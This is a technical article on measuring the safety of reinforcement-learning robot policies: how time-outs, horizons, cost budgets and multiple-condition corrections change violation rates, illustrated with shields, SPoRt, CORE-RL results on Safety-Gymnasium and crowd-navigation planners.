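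Earlier probabilistic shields evaluated each action separately, which does not limit the total risk of a violation. One of Heck and colleagues' examples has an unavoidable 10% risk and two optional risks of 10% each. If the limit is 20%, taking one optional risk is acceptable, since the total is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Taking both raises the total to 27.1%. A safe shield must therefore account for the risks the policy has already taken. On a power-management task with a limit of 1%, a shield that evaluated actions separately allowed a policy with a 47.9% probability of a violation.

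Heck and colleagues start each shield with only the safest actions. They then add choices from a log of the policy's behaviour, keeping each one only if the worst-case total stays within the limit. In the larger of their two drone-delivery tasks, a policy trained without regard to safety has a 91.2% probability of a violation. A traditional shield reduces this to zero but permits only 16% of the policy's choices. Their shield permits 26% with a limit of 5%, and 74% with a limit of 20%.

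They calculate most of these probabilities without running any episodes. Let xₜ(s) be the probability of a violation within t steps from state s. It is 1 in every violation state and 0 in every goal state. Everywhere else x₀(s) = 0, and

xₜ₊₁(s) = Σ Pr(next state s′ | s, policy) × xₜ(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. Repeating this T times and averaging over the starting distribution gives the violation rate p(T). If the episode has no time limit, as in Heck and colleagues' definition of safety, the calculation continues until the values settle. Programs called *model checkers* automate this kind of calculation. The largest model in the study has about 87,000 states, and calculating the lowest achievable violation probability from every state took less than a second.

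The exact result has no sampling error, so it needs no confidence interval and can cover events far too rare to simulate. It requires a model with known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states, and a policy whose choice in each state the tester can compute. Refuel has only 270 states and would qualify if the policy relied only on its current reading. Simulation is still necessary when the simulator is a black box or when a planner like POMCP makes each choice by random search. The accuracy of both exact answers and simulated rates depends on the accuracy of the model.

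One of Heck and colleagues' own shields still needed simulation. It changes after every episode as it collects new choices, and they warn that its reported values are statistically imprecise. In the larger drone task, its simulated violation rate is 5.0%, and the limit is 5%. If the true rate were 4.95%, a tester would need about half a million episodes for an even chance of showing that it is below 5%, whereas the proof covers this case without any episodes.

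### How speed and caution combine

A simple model can describe the pattern that the refuelling examples share. An event's *hazard* is the probability that it happens at the next step, given that the episode is still running. Suppose that at every step the hazard of a violation is v and the hazard of reaching the goal is g. These events are *competing outcomes*, because whichever happens first prevents the other.

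An episode is still running after t − 1 steps with probability (1 − v − g)ᵗ⁻¹. The probability that it has its violation exactly at step t is therefore v(1 − v − g)ᵗ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities from step 1 to step T gives

P(violation by T) = v/(v + g) × [1 − (1 − v − g)ᵀ]

The same formula with g in place of the first v gives the share of episodes that reach the goal, and (1 − v − g)ᵀ is the share that time out.

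In a hypothetical comparison, a fast policy has v = 0.0001 and g = 0.01. A cautious policy halves the violation hazard, to v = 0.00005, but finishes 20 times more slowly, with g = 0.0005.

| Horizon T | Fast: violation | Fast: time-out | Cautious: violation | Cautious: time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39% | 60% | 0.25% | 97% |
| 200 | 0.86% | 13% | 0.95% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.98% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 76% |
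| 5,000 | 0.99% | below 0.1% | 8.5% | 6% |
| No limit | 0.99% | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |

The cautious policy looks safer than the fast one at T = 50, but its violation rate is higher from T = 171 onwards and about nine times as high without a limit. Each of its steps is half as dangerous, but without a limit its episodes last 1,818 steps on average, compared with 99 for the fast policy.

Running more episodes at the short horizon would only make the misleading ranking more convincing. By the power calculation used for policies A and B, a tester needs about 23,000 episodes per policy to detect the difference at T = 50 with 80% power, but only about 1,700 to detect the opposite difference at T = 500. The test at T = 500 also takes fewer simulated steps in total, roughly 0.9 million compared with 2 million.

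Real hazards are seldom constant. A rover in Refuel cannot arrive in its first few steps, so g starts at zero, and v rises as the battery empties. The formula therefore helps explain the effect of the horizon, but it is a poor basis for predicting what happens beyond the end of a test.

### Bounds that need no assumption about time-outs

A tester can limit the eventual violation rate, meaning the rate with no time limit, without assuming anything about the hazards. At best, none of the episodes that timed out would have ended in a violation. At worst, all of them would. If n episodes contain k violations and c time-outs, the share that would eventually have a violation lies between

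k/n and (k + c)/n

Policy A had four violations and 100 time-outs in 1,000 episodes, so its bounds are 0.4% and 10.4%. Policy B had nine violations and one time-out, so its bounds are 0.9% and 1.0%. For these episodes, B's eventual rate is known to within 0.1 percentage points, while A's could be anywhere from less than half of B's to more than ten times as high.

These bounds describe only the 1,000 episodes in each test. To allow for sampling error, the tester can take the lower Clopper–Pearson limit for k violations and the upper limit for k + c. This gives 0.11% to 12.5% for A and 0.41% to 1.8% for B, each with at least 95% confidence.

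The gap between k/n and (k + c)/n is the share of episodes that timed out, and a longer horizon reduces it. For the cautious policy above, the expected bounds are 0.25% and 97.5% at T = 50. At T = 5,000 they narrow to 8.5% and 14.9%.

Knowledge about the system can narrow the bounds too. The unshielded Manhattan car had one empty battery and 43 time-outs in 100 runs, so between 1% and 44% of those runs would eventually have ended with an empty battery. The shielded car had 50 time-outs, so judging by its results alone, the figure could be as high as 50%. But the shield would have kept protecting the car after the time limit, so if the model is right, all 50 of those runs would have stayed safe.

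### Two ways to miscount

Some testers drop the time-outs and divide the violations by the number of episodes that finished. For policy A this gives 4/900, or 0.44%. This method overestimates the violation rate by step T. An episode that times out has run for all T steps without a violation, so it is a complete observation and belongs in the denominator. The error grows with the share of time-outs. For the cautious policy at T = 50, the method gives 9.1%, while the true rate by step 50 is 0.25%.

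That 9.1% is also the cautious policy's eventual rate. When both hazards are constant, unfinished episodes go on to end in the same proportions as finished ones, so dropping them doesn't bias an estimate of the eventual rate. In practice the proportions often differ. An unshielded rover with lucky moves reaches its goal early, while an unlucky one may still be driving on a nearly empty battery when time runs out. Leaving out the rovers that time out then makes the policy look safer than it is. Dropping time-outs can also make a policy look more dangerous. If a policy crashes in ten of 1,000 episodes and stays safely parked until the time limit in the other 990, dropping the time-outs gives a violation rate of 100%.

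The other mistake is to use the *Kaplan–Meier* method from medical statistics and count episodes that reached the goal as censored. An episode is *censored* if observation stops before the event of interest, so that only a lower limit on the event's time is known. A time-out is censored in this sense, because a violation might have followed. Kaplan–Meier estimates the probability of an event from data that include censored cases, and it assumes that censored episodes would have faced the same hazard as those still running. Counting arrivals as censored therefore treats a robot that has reached the goal as if it were still in danger.

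Suppose that out of ten episodes, five reach the goal at step 10, one has a violation at step 20, and four time out at step 30. Kaplan–Meier divides the one violation by the five episodes still running at step 20, which gives a violation rate of 20%. The correct figure is the *cumulative incidence*, calculated by multiplying the hazard at each step by the share of all episodes still running just before it. Here that is 1/5 × 5/10, or 10%, which matches the one violation in ten episodes.

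With constant hazards, the Kaplan–Meier estimate approaches 1 − (1 − v)ᵀ. This formula omits the goal hazard, so finishing quickly does not lower the estimate. At T = 500 it gives 4.9% for the fast policy and 2.5% for the cautious one, although the true rates are 0.98% and 2.2%. The mistake overstates the risk of both policies and reverses their ranking.

When every episode has the same horizon, the cumulative incidence at T is just k/n. The full calculation is useful when some episodes stop early for unrelated reasons, such as a simulator failure, or when the tester combines runs with different horizons.

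### When the rate by step T is the right answer

If the robot will be switched off after T steps in use, the violation rate by step T is exactly the quantity of interest. Policy A's 0.4% then needs no correction for time-outs, and the 10.4% bound would allow for later violations that could never happen.

The objection holds if switching the robot off is safe and ends the job. A rover can usually stop where it is, but a flying drone has to land, and a car may be in the middle of a junction. In those cases the episode should continue until the system is at rest.

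If someone must eventually finish the job, the relevant figure is the risk per completed job. Suppose an operator runs the cautious policy with a 50-step limit and restarts it after every time-out until it succeeds or has a violation. Each attempt has only a 0.25% chance of a violation, but only a 2.5% chance of success. The operator needs about 37 attempts on average, and the probability that they end in a violation is 9.1%, the same as with no limit.

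A second form of the objection is that many time-outs come from robots doing nothing dangerous. Carr and colleagues describe such a case in Avoid, a task in which a robot has to cross a grid without being caught by patrols. Their agent settled in a corner that the patrols could not reach. Its average score was −100, the penalty for 100 steps without reaching the goal or being caught. Its hazard there is zero, so assuming that every time-out would end in a violation greatly exaggerates the danger.

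To use this argument, the tester has to show that the robot is parked in a safe place. The log should record the state of every episode at its time-out, so the tester can check whether a violation is still possible in the model from that state. Showing that the robot is standing still is not enough, because a patrol could still hit it if it is in the patrol's path.

### Choosing the horizon

The violation rate p(T) never falls as the time limit T grows, so a developer can make a policy look safer by shortening the test. With a limit of 20 steps, the cautious policy's violation rate is below 0.1%, but it reaches its goal in only 1% of episodes, and its eventual violation rate is 9.1%. The tester should therefore fix the time limit before seeing any results and justify it by how people will use the system.

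If the system has a natural limit, such as a work shift or the longest permitted journey, T should match it. That period should include any retries and the time needed to stop safely. The tester also has to convert it into simulator steps. A one-hour shift is 3,600 steps if each step lasts a second, but 36,000 if each lasts a tenth of a second.

If the task has no natural time limit, the tester can choose T large enough that few episodes time out. The upper bound (k + c)/n has to fall below the claimed rate, so a lower claimed rate allows fewer time-outs. To support a claim that the fast policy's eventual rate is below 2%, the tester needs a horizon of at least 452 steps, even with unlimited episodes. At T = 50, 60% of the policy's episodes time out, so no number of episodes could support the claim.

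Comparing several time limits is also worthwhile. One set of long episodes gives the result for every shorter limit, as long as the log records when and how each episode ended. The exceptions are policies that take the remaining time into account, as in Hopper's last-second leap, and planners that look ahead only as far as the end of the episode. These behave differently under each limit, so they need separate runs for each.

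A plot of cumulative violations shows how the rate depends on the horizon. At each step t, the tester plots the number of violations so far divided by n, and the share of episodes still running. If the violation curve is still rising at T, a longer test would find a higher rate. If it is flat, the share still running helps to explain why. The fast policy's violation curve levels off by step 500 because nearly every episode has ended. For a policy that parks, the curve levels off while most episodes are still running. A flat stretch with only a few episodes left gives little evidence, since a small group could easily go a long time without a violation.

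If too many episodes time out, the tester can continue them from their saved final states, which takes much less simulation time than starting again. Suppose the tester continues policy A's 100 unfinished episodes to a longer limit, and 90 reach the goal, two have violations and eight are still running. A's bounds then narrow from 0.4% and 10.4% to 0.6% and 1.4%. The plan should state in advance when and how far the tester will extend a test, and the extension should cover every unfinished episode.

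### SPoRt: a safety bound that depends on episode length

The horizon affects mathematical guarantees as well as tests. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) starts with a base policy that is already fairly safe and trains a new one to perform a task better. The method bounds the new policy's violation rate before anyone runs it.

The method first runs the base policy for episodes of length T and calculates a one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound ε(T) on its violation rate. It then restricts the new policy so that, in every state, it is at most α times as likely as the base policy to choose any given action. For continuous actions, this limit applies to probability densities. If the new policy exceeds the limit, the method replaces the policy's action probabilities with the closest ones that satisfy the limit.

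An episode is a sequence of T choices, and each choice can become at most α times as likely. Any particular sequence of events, including one that ends in a violation, can therefore become at most αᵀ times as likely. Adding up all the sequences that contain a violation gives

violation rate of the new policy ≤ ε(T) × αᵀ

The second factor grows very quickly with T. If the base policy completes 10,000 episodes without a violation, ε(T) is 0.03% at 95% confidence. With α = 1.01, the new policy's bound is 0.05% for episodes of 50 steps and 4.3% for episodes of 500. From 816 steps onwards, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information. The bound stays within 1% if α is at most 1.07 for 50 steps, or 1.007 for 500. At 500 steps, the new policy can therefore hardly differ from the base policy.

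The task sets T in the derivation. Cloete and colleagues recommend the bound for tasks with short episodes and describe it as very conservative when episodes are long. Testing the new policy directly may therefore give a much lower figure, so a large bound does not mean that the policy is dangerous. A developer who shortened the episodes just to improve the bound would get a guarantee for a shorter task than the one the robot has to do.

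For some safety rules, a very short horizon makes the bound worse. Cloete and colleagues test their method on a rule that requires the system to avoid danger and reach a goal in time, so a time-out counts as a violation. Under such a rule, ε(T) falls as T grows, because more episodes finish, but αᵀ rises. With the fast policy above as the base policy, exactly known hazards and α = 1.001, the bound falls from 7.7% at T = 300 to about 2.2% near T = 700, then rises to 2.7% at T = 1,000. Under a rule that only forbids collisions, neither factor falls as T grows, so the shortest horizon always gives the lowest bound.

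## Twelve Safety-Gymnasium policies: violations and unfinished tasks in one acceptance test

The rule used to test SPoRt counted both late arrivals and violations as failures. A company that buys a trained policy may want the same, since it needs a robot that is safe and does its job. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) builds an acceptance test on this idea. The buyer can send the policy a state and receive an action, but the seller keeps the network and its training secret. This could happen, in one of the paper's motivating examples, when a telecoms operator checks radio controllers from several vendors. The buyer runs the policy in a simulator and counts an episode as failed if the robot exceeds a safety budget or leaves its task unfinished. The policy passes if the upper confidence bound on this failure rate is 5% or less.

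GS and colleagues tried the test on twelve policies, one for each pairing of four training algorithms with three simulated robots. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that maximize reward and ignore safety costs. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a penalty for cost and adjust it during training to keep the average cost near a limit. GS and colleagues trained each policy for ten million steps and then ran it for 10,000 episodes in every test condition. They used a single random seed throughout, so the results describe only these twelve networks.

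### The cost budget

The robots come from *Safety-Gymnasium*, a collection of simulated safety tasks (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). At every step the simulator returns a safety cost alongside the reward. In SafetyCar and SafetyPointGoal, a robot drives to a goal and incurs a cost when it enters any of eight hazard areas. In SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot earns reward for running forward. Under Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, the ant incurs a cost of 1 at each simulator step where its speed exceeds about 2.62 metres per second.

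GS and colleagues record a violation when the total cost of an episode exceeds a budget d:

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T > d, with d = 100

In SafetyAnt, a violation therefore takes at least 101 steps above the speed limit. The TRPO-Lagrangian ant had no violations in 10,000 episodes, but it exceeded the speed limit on about 30 steps per episode.

The total cost never falls as an episode continues, so the violation rate depends on the horizon, normally 1,000 steps. With a budget of 100, an ant that exceeds the speed limit on 11% of its steps commits a violation over 1,000 steps, with a total cost of 110, but not over 900, with a total of 99. With a horizon of 100 steps, no ant could exceed that budget. Scaling the budget with the horizon keeps the average allowance per step the same but changes the rule. An ant that speeds for its first 60 steps and then slows down stays within a budget of 100 over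 1,000 steps but exceeds a budget of 10 over the first 100. Falling over early has the same effect as a short horizon because it ends the episode before the cost can build up.

The budget matters as much as the horizon. For the TRPO-Lagrangian policies, GS and colleagues recalculated the bound on the combined failure rate with several budgets. The figures below are averages over nine conditions with small disturbances.

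| Budget | SafetyAnt | SafetyCar | SafetyPointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 79.5% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| 50 | 37.6% | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| 250 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 1.5% |

The Lagrangian policies were trained with a cost limit of 25, but they do very badly with a test budget of 25. The training limit applies to the average over episodes, as Ji and colleagues define it, while the test budget applies to each episode. With an average cost of exactly 25, up to a quarter of episodes could have a cost of 100. The TRPO-Lagrangian car had an average cost of 28.9 and exceeded 100 in 3.0% of episodes.

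A cumulative budget also lets a robot make up for high-cost steps with low-cost ones. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) consider this natural for fuel or total exposure, but less so for limits that apply at every step, such as the torque on a joint. They propose multiplying the robot's modelled chance of continuing by exp(−λ × cost) at each step. With λ = 0.01, a total cost of 100 leaves a 37% chance and a cost of 101 leaves 36%, so there is no sudden jump at the budget. But costs of 1,000 and 10,000 both leave almost no chance, so this measure can't guarantee a low average cost. For collisions with a person, the tester can set the budget to zero, so that the first collision counts as a violation.

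### What counts as an unfinished task

CORE-RL lets the buyer define task completion, for example as reaching a goal or staying stable. In one place, the paper describes task failure as early termination, and its appendix defines task failure for SafetyPointGoal as not reaching the goal. The paper gives no separate definition for SafetyCar or SafetyAnt.

The Safety-Gymnasium documentation lists only one way for a *Goal* episode to end, which is truncation at the 1,000-step limit. When the robot reaches the goal, the simulator moves the goal and the episode continues. A task failure in SafetyPointGoal should therefore be a full-length episode in which the robot never reached a goal. If the robot also stayed within the cost budget, the episode is a time-out. SafetyCar uses the same task, so its task failures are probably the same. GS and colleagues don't say whether reaching one goal per episode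 is enough to count as completing the task.

SafetyAnt has no goal to reach. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, an episode with the standard version of this robot terminates when its body height leaves the range from 0.2 to 1.0 metres, and is truncated after 1,000 steps. Task failures in SafetyAnt are probably early falls, but the paper doesn't confirm this, so the same column may count time-outs for two robots and falls for the third. A tester could check by logging `terminated` and `truncated`, which Safety-Gymnasium returns separately.

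### Nine verdicts depend on the column

The last column below lists the measures on which each policy would pass, meaning those with an upper bound of at most 5%.

| Robot | Algorithm | Task failure | Violation | Combined | Would pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt | PPO | 15.55% | 97.51% | 99.13% | none |
| SafetyAnt | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.58% | 79.72% | 80.93% | task |
| SafetyAnt | TRPO | 1.46% | 99.78% | 99.88% | task |
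| SafetyAnt | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | all three |
| SafetyCar | PPO | 0.00% | 19.52% | 19.52% | task |
| SafetyCar | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.10% | 3.74% | 13.69% | safety |
| SafetyCar | TRPO | 0.00% | 19.70% | 19.70% | task |
| SafetyCar | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | task and safety |
| SafetyPointGoal | PPO | 0.00% | 10.60% | 10.60% | task |
| SafetyPointGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.80% | 2.02% | 7.75% | safety |
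| SafetyPointGoal | TRPO | 0.00% | 12.28% | 12.28% | task |
| SafetyPointGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | all three |

Nine policies would pass on task completion alone and five on safety alone, but only two pass the combined test. The high violation rates for ants trained without a cost penalty are to be expected, because the reward encourages the ant to run as fast as it can and Safety-Gymnasium sets the speed limit at half the top speed of a trained PPO policy.

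The PPO-Lagrangian car would pass on safety alone, because its violation rate of 3.74% has an upper bound of 4.20%. But it fails its task in 10.10% of episodes, and its combined rate is 13.69%. The separate rates add up to 13.84%, which is 0.15 percentage points above the combined rate, so 15 episodes (0.15%) had both a violation and a task failure. Subtracting this overlap from the published rates leaves 9.95% of episodes with only a task failure and 3.59% with only a violation. The remaining 86.31% had neither.

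The TRPO-Lagrangian car would pass on either measure by itself, with upper bounds of 1.95% for task failure and 3.41% for violations. Its combined rate of 4.60% is also below the pass mark, but the upper bound is 5.10%, so the policy fails by a tenth of a percentage point. It would pass if GS and colleagues did not correct for testing it in several conditions.

### Correcting for many conditions

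A 90% upper bound has up to a 10% chance of being below the true rate. GS and colleagues tested most policies in grids of nine noise conditions. If each of nine independent bounds had a 10% chance of being too low, at least one would be too low with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error among the tests. With nine conditions, each bound is allowed a 10%/9, or 1.1%, chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one bound is wrong cannot exceed the sum of these chances, so it is at most 10%, even if the results depend on one another.

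Splitting the permitted error δ across more conditions raises the upper bound on the TRPO-Lagrangian ant's violation rate. With no violations in n episodes, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). For 10,000 episodes and one condition, this gives 0.023%. With nine conditions, δ falls to 0.0111 and the bound rises to 0.045%, which the paper lists as 0.0004. Even with 1,000 conditions, the bound would be only 0.092%.

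The correction matters more near the pass mark. If only one condition were tested, the TRPO-Lagrangian car would pass, because its 460 failures in 10,000 episodes give a bound of 4.88%. With nine conditions, the limit is 450 failures in each, so it fails. GS and colleagues also tested this car with small adversarial disturbances to its sensors and actions, and it passed in two of the nine conditions. Its combined failure rates ranged from 4.43% to 4.82%, close enough that all nine conditions could share a true rate of about 4.65%. A policy with that rate has roughly a 25% chance of passing in any one condition, so the buyer can learn little from the two passes about which disturbances the car can handle.

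The correction is necessary because CORE-RL approves a policy for some conditions and not others. The approved set is called the policy's *operational design domain*, and a single bad bound would add an unsafe condition to it. A buyer who accepts a policy only if it passes in every condition doesn't need the correction. Without it, a policy whose true failure rate exceeds 5% in one condition has at most a 10% chance of passing there, and therefore of being accepted.

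GS and colleagues apply the same correction to bounds on average cost and reward, using Hoeffding's inequality. The margin is the range of possible totals multiplied by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), a factor of about 0.015 here. Costs range from 0 to 1,000, so the margin is 15 and the car's average cost of 28.9 has an upper bound of 43.9. Longer episodes widen the range and therefore the margin. For reward, the margin is 300, which implies a range of 20,000. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy in SafetyPointGoal averages a reward of 21.7, so its lower bound is −278, too low to be useful to a buyer.

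The appendix also covers shorter tests of a single condition. In these, 45 episodes without a failure support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. One failure raises the requirement to 77 episodes, and two raise it to 105. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only when certification still looks achievable after the early results. Unless the tester adjusts the bound, extending the test from 45 to 77 and then 105 episodes raises the chance of passing a policy with a 5% failure rate from 10% to 18%.

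### Noise that lowers the violation rate

To imitate poor sensors, GS and colleagues added random noise to the readings that the policy receives, scaled to the range of each reading. For the PPO car, with normally distributed noise and no noise in its actions, the published rates give these outcomes:

| Observation noise | Task done, no violation | Task done, violation | Task failed, no violation | Task failed, violation |
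|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.48% | 19.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 25.50% | 4.36% | 59.88% | 10.26% |
| 0.10 | 16.28% | 3.06% | 69.93% | 10.73% |

As sensor noise rises from 0 to 0.10, the car's violation rate falls from 19.52% to 13.79%, while its task failure rate rises from 0 to 80.66%. The share of episodes in which it completes its task without a violation falls from 80% to 16%, although the car would seem safer if judged on violations alone. An operator who needed 100 completed tasks would expect about 20 episodes with a violation at zero noise and 71 at 0.10, because the car would need many more attempts.

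The paper doesn't establish why the violation rate falls. Shorter episodes are an unlikely explanation, because SafetyCar episodes normally run for all 1,000 steps. The car may lose its way and cross the hazards less often, but the published results don't include its routes or its time in hazards. Even in episodes where the car completes its task, the violation rate is lower with noise (15.8%) than without it (19.5%). If reaching one goal is enough to complete the task, the car could then wander for the remaining steps.

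The same noise raises the violation rate for the other three cars, from 3.74% to 20.35% for PPO-Lagrangian, from 19.70% to 21.99% for TRPO and from 3.00% to 14.24% for TRPO-Lagrangian. The TRPO-Lagrangian car's average reward also drops from 23.4 to −1.5. *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains that the total reward in these tasks can become negative when the robot moves far from the goal. A lost car may drive into hazards or away from them, so the noise can raise or lower the violation rate.

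In SafetyAnt without observation noise, the PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO ants violate the budget in 97.51%, 79.72% and 99.78% of episodes. With noise of 0.05, all three have no violations in 10,000 episodes, but they fail their tasks in 85.70%, 62.55% and 93.56% of episodes. If these failures are early falls, many ants may not have lasted long enough to exceed the budget. Early falls can't be the whole explanation, because the PPO-Lagrangian ant completed its task without a violation in 37% of episodes. If completion means staying upright to the end, the noise must also have slowed the ant down.

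A similar pattern appears without any noise. GS and colleagues tested the cars in two versions of rearranged surroundings, which they call mild and hard. In the mild version, the PPO-Lagrangian car's violation rate falls from 3.74% to 1.48%, but the car fails its task in 61.55% of episodes, up from 10.10%. The labels don't reliably indicate danger, since the PPO car's violation rate is higher in the mild version (90.94%) than in the hard one (68.26%).

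### One failure rate or two

GS and colleagues argue for a combined rate because a robot that ends every episode immediately has no violations, while one that always reaches its goal may routinely break the safety limits. The combined rate counts both kinds of failure and measures how often the robot is safe and successful in the same episode. A policy with a 4% violation rate and a 4% task failure rate would meet a 5% limit on each, but up to 8% of its episodes could fail in one way or the other.

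The combined rate gives an unfinished task the same weight as a violation. By that measure, the PPO-Lagrangian car, at 13.69%, is better than the PPO car, at 19.52%. A delivery company might still prefer the PPO car because it always completes its task, but a safety regulator would notice that it has five times the violation rate of the PPO-Lagrangian car.

Counting violations and task failures together can also hide rare violations. The TRPO-Lagrangian ant had 81 task failures and no violations. Suppose a software update caused ten violations in the next 10,000 episodes. The combined rate would rise from 0.81% to at most 0.91%, a difference that chance could easily produce. If violations were counted separately, the change from zero to ten would be strong evidence that the update had made the ant less safe.

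Separate columns also let the buyer set a stricter limit for the more serious failure. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy in SafetyPointGoal passes CORE-RL with violations in 2.09% of its episodes. If the buyer allowed up to 5% task failures but only 0.1% violations, the ant trained with TRPO-Lagrangian would be the only one of the twelve to pass. A robot that does nothing would still fail the task limit. CORE-RL publishes both columns, so a buyer could apply such limits without running more episodes.

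Neither approach works well if the definition of a completed task is too easy to satisfy. When GS and colleagues delayed the PPO car's actions by five steps, its violation rate fell from 19.52% to 12.38% and it never failed its task, so its combined rate fell by the same amount. But the same delay reduced the TRPO-Lagrangian car's average reward from 23.4 to 18.6, which suggests it made less progress. If the PPO car also slowed down, it could have reached fewer goals per episode without failing any more tasks. The number of goals reached would show whether the delay had made the car safer or only less productive.

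## A service robot among pedestrians: time-outs as a sign of freezing

A robot that moves through crowds can also look safe because it makes little progress, since it cannot drive into anything while it is stopped. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres to avoid a collision.

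The planner is usually too pessimistic, because a usable path typically exists, as Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. Suppose several people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor, leaving no gap. A planner that predicts their movements independently of the robot's will find no way through, even if its predictions are perfect, but the people would make room as the robot approached. Trautman and Krause showed that freezing has little to do with the individual predictions or their uncertainty. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues later modelled this cooperation and studied it in 488 robot runs through dense crowds.

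### Time limits and what a time-out contains

Papers on crowd navigation usually report success, collision and time-out rates side by side, and the time-out rate is the usual stand-in for freezing. Their time limits differ. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2027), in *TASC*, stop each episode after 20 seconds. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, allow 50 seconds. An earlier version of that study, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SoNIC*, gives the distance to the goal as 8 to 12 metres. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiCrowd*, allow three times as long as the straight-line route would take. All these robots have a top speed of one metre per second, which gives a common scale:

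| Study | Time limit | Distance to goal | Limit ÷ fastest possible trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmir and colleagues | 20 s | 3–7 m | 2.9 to 6.7 |
| Yao and colleagues | 50 s | 8–12 m | 4.2 to 6.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | depends on route | varies | 3 |

A fixed limit gives short routes more slack than long ones. A robot that takes 40 seconds to reach a goal 10 metres away succeeds under the 50-second limit, but it would time out under the rule in *HiCrowd*, which allows 30 seconds.

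Zhu and colleagues tested five planners on the same 500 episodes, which they built from recordings of real pedestrians. In one version, the pedestrians follow their recorded paths and ignore the robot. In the other, the simulator moves them with ORCA, a rule under which each party takes half the responsibility for avoiding the other. ORCA is also one of the five planners. Of the others, HiCrowd steers the robot towards groups of people going its way, MPC is HiCrowd without the group-following, and CrowdAttn and SARL are trained networks.

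| Planner | People react: success / collision / time-out | People ignore robot: success / collision / time-out |
|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 100% / 0% / 0% | 88% / 12% / 0% |
| MPC | 98% / 0% / 2% | 76% / 9% / 15% |
| CrowdAttn | 100% / 0% / 0% | 55% / 44% / 1% |
| ORCA | 77% / 0% / 23% | 61% / 26% / 13% |
| SARL | 78% / 0% / 22% | 24% / 71% / 5% |

When people react to the robot, no planner collides, and every failure is a time-out. ORCA times out in 23% of these episodes, but its robot stands still in only about 1% of time steps. It travels 40 metres per episode on average, compared with 19 metres for HiCrowd. Most of its time-outs therefore come from long detours, which count as unnecessary manoeuvres in the definition of freezing. A robot can also freeze briefly and still arrive in time. In a second set of episodes, with artificial crowds that ignored the robot, MPC stood still in about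 2% of time steps and never timed out.

When the recorded people ignore the robot, MPC collides in 9% of episodes and HiCrowd in 12%. But another 15% of MPC's episodes time out. By the bounds used for policy A, between 9% and 24% of MPC's episodes would eventually have ended in a collision. HiCrowd's figure stays at 12% because none of its episodes time out.

In a more extreme case, Yao and colleagues tested a *social-force* planner, which steers the robot by imaginary forces that pull it towards the goal and push it away from people. It collided in 21.4% of 1,250 episodes, timed out in 63.0% and reached the goal in 15.6%. ORCA collided in 27.5% and reached the goal in 67.8%. The social-force planner therefore collided in a smaller share of episodes, but it had 137 collisions for every 100 arrivals, compared with ORCA's 41. When Yao and colleagues clustered the pedestrians into tight groups,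 the social-force planner never timed out but collided in 97.4% of episodes.

### TASC: few time-outs and many collisions

Malmir and colleagues developed TASC for a commercial service robot that cannot move sideways and, because its sensors face forward, never reverses. They trained it with PPO in a simulated 10-by-10-metre room, where pedestrians walk back and forth across a circle. An episode ends when the robot reaches its goal, touches a pedestrian, comes too close to a wall or runs out of time. They tested the policy in 10,000 episodes at each of three crowd sizes.

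| Pedestrians | Success | Pedestrian collision | Wall collision | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 29 (0.3%) |
| 7 | 89.2% | 8.6% | 2.2% | 29 (0.3%) |
| 10 | 78.8% | 17.4% | 3.6% | 43 (0.4%) |

The time-out rate barely depends on the number of pedestrians. If it were the same with five and ten pedestrians, a split of time-outs at least as uneven as 29 to 43 would occur about one time in eight. But pedestrian collisions nearly quadruple, and the time limit cuts off almost none of them. Without the limit, between 17.4% and 17.8% of the episodes with ten pedestrians would have ended in a pedestrian collision.

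A low time-out rate doesn't show that a robot copes well with crowds. TASC receives an estimate of how long until the robot would touch each pedestrian. Malmir and colleagues ran the trained policy with this input fixed at its safest value, so every pedestrian appeared harmless. With ten pedestrians, time-outs fell from 0.4% to 0.0%, but collisions rose to 56.5%.

The time-out column can still show faults that don't appear in the collision column. Malmir and colleagues trained eight more policies, four with the time-to-contact feature and four without it. Six of them stood still in an empty room, but all eight drove normally when at least one pedestrian was present.

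### A reward that discourages waiting

During training, TASC earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 50 for hitting a pedestrian, hitting a wall or timing out. Suppose the robot faces a dense crowd and can either wait until time runs out or push through. Pushing through leads to a collision with probability q and otherwise to the goal. If G is the reward for the goal, C the penalty for a collision and W the penalty for a time-out, pushing through has the higher expected score when

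G(1 − q) − Cq > −W, so q < (G + W)/(G + C)

With all three set to 50, the right-hand side is 1, so pushing through is better unless a collision is certain. Without a time-out penalty, the robot should push through only if the risk of a collision is below 50%. With a collision penalty of 500 and a time-out penalty of 50, the threshold is 18%.

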